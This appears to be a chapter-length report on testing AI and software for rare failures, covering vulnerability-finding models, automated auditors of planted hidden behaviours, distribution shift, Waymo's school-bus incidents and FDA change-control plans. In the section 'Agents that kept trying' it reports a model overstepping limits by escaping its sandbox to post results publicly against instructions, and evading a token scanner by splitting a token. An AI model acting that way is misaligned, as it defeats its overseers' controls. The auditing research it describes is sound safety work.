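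Developers often ask a language model the same question several times and take the majority answer. This doesn't correct the error if the model nearly always gets that question wrong, because the majority will be wrong too. Rewording the question changes the input only slightly, but Angell and colleagues' experiment showed that a model may do much worse on the new wording.

### Reading the code

Testers can also look inside the program, which can reveal flaws that heavy testing has missed. FFmpeg, a free software library that decodes video for most browsers, phones and streaming services, is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports that Anthropic's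 model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg.

The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices and each slice into small blocks of pixels. To decode a block, FFmpeg sometimes uses pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both are in the same slice. It keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to. The table's 16-bit entries can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice". But the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit, so a frame with 65,536 slices has one numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block at the edge of that slice, it can treat an empty position as a neighbour in the same slice, write data outside the memory it reserved, and crash.

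Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the flaw doesn't affect them. Anthropic said automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If each run had used a random slice number between 0 and 65,535, about 76 would have used the one that triggers the flaw. But the tests rarely or never included frames with enough slices to reach it. A tester who notices that a 32-bit counter feeds a 16-bit table needs only one test file to expose the flaw.

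Carlini and colleagues gave the model FFmpeg's source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for its patches, according to PiunikaWeb, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company. The flaw the model found was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

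Access to the code was not enough by itself, because human programmers had been reading the same code for years. Carlini and colleagues also ran models of different ability once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, and the earlier models took complete control of none. On this measure, a more capable tester finds more with the same number of runs.

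But even a very capable tester has to make many attempts. Searching FFmpeg for flaws took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000, and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

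Finding these flaws didn't show that no others remained. In July, InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reported another 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, disclosed by the security company JFrog, that could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. Anthropic's model may have found it too, since Anthropic had not yet published most of its findings.

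Carlini and colleagues chose memory errors partly because a standard tool detects them automatically and, in their experience, without false alarms. The assistant's file-cutting defect doesn't cause a crash, so an AI system that suspected the defect from reading the code would need another way to confirm it.

### Reading the weights

A language model's weights can't be read line by line, but testers with access to them can study the model's internal activity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's work, argues that this might reveal risks that no search would find. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, testers can calculate that the probability of catastrophe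 is one in 10⁴⁰ without finding a catastrophic input.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features activate independently. If the same kind of input activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the error rates of separately written programs.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a clearer example of an event that is hard to observe but whose probability is easy to estimate. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would give it, because the outputs behave like random numbers. In ARC's experiments on language models, however, importance sampling gave better estimates than methods based on modeling internal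 activity.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some defects are beyond the reach of any efficient tester, however capable.

### Automated auditors and planted behaviours

To measure how good an automated tester is, researchers need systems whose defects they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such systems by training copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, making up citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the copies not to admit to their behaviour.

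The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a copy at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a third model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor could always chat with the copy, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
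|---|---|
| A helper model writes many openings for the copy to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the copy to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the copy's answers | 51.6% |
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the copy's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which don't use the copy's weights or internal activity. Tools that do use them helped with some copies, but on average they made the auditor worse on the copies trained most strongly against confession. One reason is that they distracted the auditor. Copies steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed up these false leads.

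Access to a model's internals appeared more useful in earlier work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tools for examining those internals and a search of the training data were key to finding one hidden objective. A separate red-teaming agent in the same paper, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. The best tools probably depend on how the behaviour got into the model.

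Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. The chat-only auditor found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 investigations. It almost never found another, in which the copy gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. If every chat-only investigation had the average 35.5% chance of success, five of them would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But repeating the investigation hardly helps with a behaviour like the second one because, as Sheshadri and colleagues write in their summary, the auditor "cannot identify something it never observes".

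One of the tools did find this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one copy and 14 of 16 of another, although the trigger was rare in ordinary conversation. The tool made the copy write messages as if it were the user. The copy had been trained on many conversations with Anthropic researchers, so some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the auditor the idea of testing how the copy treated such users.

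An investigation that finds nothing is modest evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that the model has one, and they can reliably confirm or dismiss each of the auditor's guesses. If the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours, an investigation that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds 35.5%, the chance falls only to 6.7%.

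Auditors do better on models that don't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. The pair identified all three and did not flag the other two. But an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

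### How many tests a good inspector saves

The 3/p formula does not depend on the tester's ability. A more capable tester may judge the results better but needs just as many random tests.

A more capable tester needs fewer random tests when it finds and repairs defects before random testing begins. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound is proportional to the number of defects. If an inspector first removes 90 of a program's 100 defects, rare and frequent alike, the number of tests needed to reach an expected failure rate of one in a million falls from 37 million to 3.7 million. Removing 99 reduces it to about 370,000.

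To justify running fewer tests, developers have to know what share of defects the inspector finds, and they can measure that only on defects they already know about. Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their own copies, because the kind of narrow training they used leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity.

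Like a judge, an inspector can miss the same kind of defect every time. If the coding assistant wrote the faulty file-splitting routine because it misunderstood how the blocks should end, another copy of the same model may well make the same mistake and approve the routine. Ten more copies would probably approve it too, but one test on a 3,000-line file would expose the fault.

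## Do test results hold when the system is used in new ways?

A bound on a failure rate holds only for the conditions of use that the tests sampled, and those conditions can change even if nobody changes the system. Statisticians call a difference between test inputs and the inputs the system receives in use a *distribution shift*.

### How a shift multiplies a rare failure rate

Suppose the coding assistant garbles every file stored in an old Japanese text encoding, and makes no other mistakes. Such files turn up in one test task in a million, so the failure rate is one in a million. A run of a million random tasks has a 37% chance of including none of them. Then a Japanese bank signs up, and one task in 100 involves such a file, which makes the failure rate ten thousand times higher.

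To see how bad a shift can be in general, let p(x) be the probability of input x in testing, p′(x) its probability in service, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate in testing is R = Σ p(x)f(x). In service it is

R′ = Σ p′(x)f(x) = Σ p(x) × [p′(x)/p(x)] × f(x).

The ratio in square brackets is how much more common each input has become. If M is the largest of these ratios, replacing every ratio with M cannot lower the sum, so R′ ≤ M × R.

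In the example M is 10,000, and the failure rate rises by that full factor because the inputs that became more common are the ones that fail. If the assistant handled Japanese files correctly and failed on something else, the bank's arrival would hardly affect its failure rate. In general, the failure rate is multiplied by the average of the ratio over the failures that occur under test conditions, which can be anything from zero to M.

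Developers who know M can allow for it by testing more. After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate in service is 3M/n instead of 3/n. If M is 100, showing that the system fails at most once in a million uses takes 300 million clean tests instead of 3 million.

Two versions with the same test results can react very differently to the same change in use. If one version garbles Japanese files and another garbles an equally rare kind of Russian file, both fail once in a million test tasks. When a bank starts using the system for Japanese files, the first version starts failing once in 100 tasks, but the second does not.

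### Why developers rarely know M

M often depends on the rarest inputs, and a sample contains little information about them. Suppose the developers have a log of 100,000 earlier tasks with no Japanese files. By the rule of three, such files made up at most three tasks in 100,000, with 95% confidence, so the bank's rate of one in 100 is at least a 333-fold increase. The log sets no upper limit on the increase, which could be 10,000-fold or a millionfold.

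With text, M can be enormous even when a shift is harmless. If new users write in a slightly different style that makes each word of a 1,000-word request 1% more likely, the whole request becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and a bound that allows for such a large increase is useless in practice. Testers can instead group inputs into kinds, such as files by encoding, and compare how common each kind is before and after the shift. This gives a manageable M, but the bound then holds only if the failure rate within each kind stays the same.

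The calculation also requires the probabilities in service, which developers usually want to know before service begins. If service includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the tests, M is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

### Where shifts come from

Users and the world around them change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

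A more capable system also gets new tasks. People who know that an assistant can only make short repairs will ask it for short repairs. If a new version can work for hours, they will give it whole projects, which don't appear in the old version's logs.

The system's own actions also affect which situations it encounters. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, runs into an obstacle such as a blocked network connection and gives up with probability one half after each failed attempt to get past it. It makes a 50th attempt at about one in 560 trillion obstacles, so no test will show what it does at that point. A later version gives up after only 2% of failed attempts, and it makes a 50th attempt at 37% of obstacles. Users send both versions the same tasks, but the later version is about 200 trillion times as likely to reach a point where it has already failed 49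 times.

### Driverless cars and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. On 22 September, one of them, with no one at the wheel, stopped at a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it and down its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation that October and reported both the mileage and the incident in its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

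NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The priority-vehicle features had not caused this problem before, but now they received different inputs. Modifying one part of a system can therefore cause a distribution shift for another part that nobody has modified. This is a separate issue from whether miles driven on the old software still count as evidence about the new software.

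Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 17 million miles in the two months before the last citation, so the failure was rare per mile. It must have been far more frequent per stopped school bus, because most miles don't include one. A fleet that spent its mornings on school runs would have had a much higher failure rate per mile with the same software.

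Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and reported no collisions. It believed the cars were now better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the incidents continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software with the Austin school district's buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, including one on 12 January.

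*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes that incident. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A test of the software alone would probably have counted this as a success, because it would have left out the person who made the mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers do not set a high standard here.

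The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has since opened a further inquiry, into 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Part of that period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run, so the clean record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The record also depends on where someone is looking for violations. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing cars. The Los Angeles school district, where Waymo's cars also drive, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents.

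### Agents that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI was similarly surprised by a language model it had built to work on its own for very long periods and had given to staff for limited, monitored use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions ask entrants to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the outside network. It found one and posted its results publicly, a step earlier models had given up on.

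In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in the command. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token and each step could look acceptable on its own.

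Earlier models usually stopped at obstacles and returned to the user, so people designing tests for them had little reason to check what happens after an hour of failed attempts. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, a problem that short tests cannot reveal. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it ran or how many went wrong, so its account gives no failure rate.

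The GitHub post also changed the test conditions for other systems. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other entrants had already seen and used the method. One was Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was evaluating the model on the same benchmark.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by building tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may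 then behave differently, but replayed conversations look much like real use to them.

The researchers applied the method to several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, though OpenAI had already released the model by then. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as bad answers per 100,000.

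| Kind of answer | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violent content | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Of the nine kinds of content for which the researchers could also compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, the forecast was too low for six, too high for two and exact for one. A developer who relied on these forecasts would underestimate the problem more often than overestimate it.

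The forecasts were better at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven. But when Williams and colleagues assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, they did about as well overall as with the replays. The replays had an advantage mainly where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

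The largest forecasting error was a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 such answers per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own post-release conversations. These inputs came from the right distribution, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

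That figure is a rare direct measurement of how a distribution shift changes failure rates, and the effect is fairly small. But it applies to two similar chat models that the same kinds of people used in the same way. The researchers left out business customers, programmers who access the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files. They warn against treating the result as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Replaying an older model's conversations would not have revealed the long-running model's sandbox escape, because those conversations never reached the point where the long-running model spent an hour trying to get out.

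Replaying an agent's work is also harder, because an agent changes files and contacts other computers, and running an unreleased model on live systems risks the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model was asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

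Outside testers can't see the company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the company's conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The old conversations are useful to testers who have nothing better, but two or three years of change in how people use ChatGPT evidently make the predictions worse.

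Even a perfectly realistic replay is subject to the rule of three. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such rare failures.

### Catching a shift in service

Developers can also release a system in stages and monitor its behavior. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because reviewing one action at a time had missed the split token. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions with these safeguards, it caught considerably more of the bad actions and judged all those it missed to be of low severity.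 It then restored limited access.

Staged release works best when a shift makes failures common. The coding assistant fails on one in 100 tasks for the Japanese bank, so a failure will almost certainly appear within the first 500. But if a shift raises the failure rate from one in a billion to one in a million, the first failure will take about a million uses to appear, and detecting it helps little if nobody can undo it. Monitoring also requires a judge that can recognise failures in real use, where there are no prepared answers to check against.

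Waymo's monitoring detected a car moving off too early at a school bus on 22 September, about a week after the faulty release had rolled out broadly across the fleet. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company finished installing the fix on 17 November. The cars kept carrying passengers in the meantime.

A developer can also limit the conditions of use until a repair is ready. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because its cars could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving in the meantime. NHTSA also reports that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps when its cars risked driving into standing water on faster roads. Such limits are easier to enforce for a taxi fleet than for a language model, whose users can type anything.

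The first users of a staged release also differ from later ones. OpenAI's employees, for example, probably give a model different tasks than the public does. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial release can partly correct for the mismatch between testing and deployment, but not for later changes in use. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

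## Does the old version's record count for the modified one?

Suppose the coding assistant has completed 30 million tasks without a failure, enough to put its failure rate below one in 10 million with 95% confidence. It then rewrites its file-splitting routine and starts cutting the end off a customer's file once in 50,000 tasks. The 30 million tasks are still good evidence about the old version, which nobody runs any more, but they did not test the faulty code because it did not exist yet.

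The rule of three estimates a system's failure rate from a sample of that system's own uses. To apply the old version's sample to the new version, the developers also need to argue that the change did no harm, and that argument may be wrong.

### When an operating record counts

Engineers often want to reuse a component because it has run for years without trouble. The safety standard IEC 61508 calls this "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for the 3/p formula, such as independent uses and an identical distribution of inputs, apply to an operating record too. The record must also include only uses that the software started in a known state, and it must include every failure, even those masked by another failure.

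None of these conditions explicitly forbids modifying the software, but they require the chance of failure to stay constant, and a modification can change it. The evidence also applies only to the machine code and hardware that were tested. Strictly, then, compiling the same source code with a newer compiler produces a program without a record. This matters in practice because compilers can introduce faults, as one did at Anthropic in 2025.

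*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating critical software, states that the software must be exactly the same throughout, with "no updated versions!" It also rejects the compromise of accepting a slightly different system with slightly less confidence. Software has many choice points where a tiny difference sends it down another path, so a small change can have a large effect.

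Some engineers reject this kind of statistics for software altogether. Ladkin (2022) replied to two of them in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, arguing that their counterexamples violate the conditions the statistics require.

### Replacing a system by one thought to be better

Developers usually modify a system because they expect to improve it, and that expectation should count as some evidence about the new system's reliability. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much weight it should get. The tester knows something about the old system's failure rate and has a confidence c that the new system fails no more often. Many beliefs about the new system fit those two facts, so the method uses the one with the highest expected failure rate, which gives a worst-case result.

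In one example, the tester is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 11%, and the new system fails every time if either is justified. Before any tests, the tester must then expect a failure about once in nine uses. Ten tests without a failure lower this worst-case estimate to about one in 200, and 1,000 lower it to one in 960.

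But no number of clean tests can bring the claimed failure rate below one in 1,000, because the tester's assumptions allow the new system to be exactly as bad as the old one, and the old one to fail at a rate of exactly one in 1,000. To claim a lower rate, the tester needs grounds for thinking that the old system may be much better than its bound. For example, if the tester also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no defects, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to one in 27,000.

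Littlewood and colleagues also compared their results with the ordinary formula, which ignores the old system. If a tester knows the old system in detail and is completely certain that the new one is no worse, 100,000 failure-free tests support a failure rate of about one in 38,000. The ordinary formula requires 175,000 tests to support that rate at 99% confidence. If the tester is only 90% certain that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 tests support a rate of only one in 8,800, for which the ordinary formula requires about 40,000. The comparison is rough, because it sets an expected rate against a 99% bound, but a 10% doubt can evidently cancel the whole benefit of the old record.

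Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the tester is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this prior gives an expected failure rate of one in 12,100 after 10,000 clean tests, while the worst case is one in 7,200. The new system might only match the old one where the old one was excellent. Where the old one was poor, the new one might be just good enough to get through the tests, so clean results would not rule it out as quickly as they would a poor system.

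The model depends on c, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated it. For a repair, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers' fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in new conditions that people believe are no harder. Engineers held that belief when they reused an Ariane 4 guidance unit in the Ariane 5 rocket, and they were wrong.

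### When doubt swamps the number

Suppose the old version of the assistant fails once in 10 million uses. The developers are 95% sure that a modification did no harm, and they think that a harmful one would fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance that the next use fails is then

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 20,000, which is 500 times worse than the old rate. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt. If the old version had been perfect, the answer would still be one in 20,000. To claim a rate within a factor of two of the old one, the developers would have to be 99.99% sure that the change was harmless.

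*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if there is a flaw. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, but it can't be lower by more than one in a billion.

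Being 99.99% sure of an argument is also rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. For ordinary software repairs, others derived a correction factor of 0.85 from Adams's records, which suggests that even 95% confidence is too high.

The developers' other guess, that a harmful change makes the system fail once in 1,000 uses, matters just as much. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the worst case without that guess. If someone has a doubt x that the failure rate is below y, and can say nothing more about it, the probability of failure could be as high as x + y − xy. Here that is 5%, or one failure in 20 uses.

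Testing the new version reduces the doubt. The table treats the old rate as known. It gives the expected failure rate after tests with no failures, first with a harmful rate of one in 1,000 and then with the worst possible harmful rate, using Littlewood and colleagues' formula.

| Clean tests of the new version | A harmful change fails once in 1,000 uses | A harmful change could fail at any rate |
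|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 8.4 million |

If a harmful change always causes one failure in 1,000 uses, 10,000 tests without a failure all but rule it out. If the change could cause failures at any rate, the most troublesome rate is about the lowest the tests can detect, and it takes far more testing to re-establish the reliability claimed for the old version.

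The old record still helps a lot in this example. After 100,000 clean tests, a tester with no record and a uniform prior could claim an average failure rate of about one in 100,000, compared with one in 3.4 million here. However, that gain depends entirely on the 95%. Even with the lower average, there may still be a nearly 2% chance that the new version fails 100 times as often as the old one.

### Regression tests, modules and comparisons

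The most common way to argue that a change did no harm is regression testing, which means rerunning tasks that earlier versions handled correctly. A failure shows that the change broke something, but a pass is weaker evidence. If 500 regression tasks resemble real use, they have only a 39% chance of catching a change that makes the system fail once in 1,000 uses. If developers start with a 5% doubt that the change did this, passing all 500 tasks lowers the doubt to 3.1%, and the failure rate they can claim improves from one in 20,000 to one in 32,000.

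Real regression tests are better than random ones at catching old mistakes, because developers often add a task after each failure. They are worse at catching mistakes that only the new code could make. For example, if the old routine correctly handled files of exactly 3,000 lines, developers had no reason to add a task with a file of that length.

Another argument for counting the old record is that the change affected only one module. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, tests this argument on an invented temperature sensor whose software, version 1.4, has run for half a million hours without a failure. The supplier has to switch to a newer auxiliary chip and has excellent evidence that the new chip executes every old instruction exactly as before. But in a new customer's harsher plant, the new chip reports several errors at once, the old logging code runs out of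 memory, and the sensor fails about every two weeks.

The supplier repairs the logging code and releases version 1.5. The code that processes temperatures has not changed, and an analysis shows that the new logging code does not interfere with it, so the proofs about the processing code still hold. Assessors therefore accept the sensor for modest safety requirements. But the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. A later customer needs a failure rate that takes about 3 million hours to establish, and buys from a rival that logs less and never changes its software. Requiring a new record can therefore penalise the more careful supplier.

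A module boundary also protects unchanged code only if that code still receives the same inputs. In Waymo's school-bus incidents, it did not.

For ordinary code, the best argument comes from running the old and new file-splitting routines on the files from all 30 million recorded tasks and comparing the results. The defect would appear about 600 times. If a corrected routine matched the old one on every file, it would in effect have passed 30 million tests, because the old results were right. The old record would then transfer in full, as long as the conditions of use stayed the same.

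This works because a computer can do all the checking without knowing the right answers. When the developers intend a change to alter the results, someone has to judge every difference. That means a manageable 3,000 judgements if the two versions differ on one task in 10,000, but 3 million if they differ on one in ten.

### When the change is to learned weights

These arguments are much weaker when the modification is retraining. Any weight in a language model may contribute to any answer, so developers usually cannot identify a module that retraining left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent edits only the code around a fixed model, so the model itself stays the same, though the agent's new tools change what the model reads.

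Comparing outputs also fails, because models usually pick words partly at random, and even two runs of the same version rarely produce the same long answer. Almost every pair of answers would differ, so 30 million comparisons would again require 30 million judgements.

Developers could instead compare how likely each version is to give the same answer. If the new version never makes any answer more than R times as likely as the old version did, its failure rate is at most R times the old one. But R, like the largest ratio M for a shift in inputs, can be enormous for long texts even if the change is harmless. Developers also can't measure the ratio on prompts they haven't tried.

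A model's probabilities change smoothly as its weights change, without the abrupt branches of ordinary code. This gives some reason to think light retraining is safer than a code edit, but a small change in probability can still make a rare failure much more common. For example, a rise from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the failure 10,000 times as likely.

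Regression tests still work on a retrained model, within the same limits as before, but developers have to run each task several times. Littlewood and colleagues' model still applies because it treats both versions as black boxes, but it is hard to see what would justify a high value of c. Methods such as Reichherzer and colleagues' ALE can compare two versions that both show no failures, which gives some evidence about one specified failure at a time.

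### How the FDA handles devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long relied on a version of "no worse than the old one". In its simplified approval process, 510(k), the maker of a new medical device must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues list this among the informal claims that, as far as they knew, nobody had defined statistically.

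For devices that contain AI, the FDA also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future modifications before making them. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. Vecchione, reporting on an earlier version of the guidance in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, writes that a plan should describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

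The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals, and commit in advance to a set of test images and a minimum score. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

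Under a plan like this, the old version's record does not count for the new one. The FDA reviews the acceptance test once, and each new version has to pass it on its own results. This is a sensible way to control common errors, but a few thousand test images cannot rule out rare ones. The manufacturer also has to know in advance what kinds of change it will make, which is difficult if the system devises its own modifications.

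Regulators elsewhere are interested in the same approach. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance intended to align national rules for software.

Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The paper sets no policy and is open for comment until 19 October. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the devices can change through their underlying model, prompts, guardrails and other parts. The manufacturer may not control all of these. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying foundation model as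 well as the manufacturer's own model.

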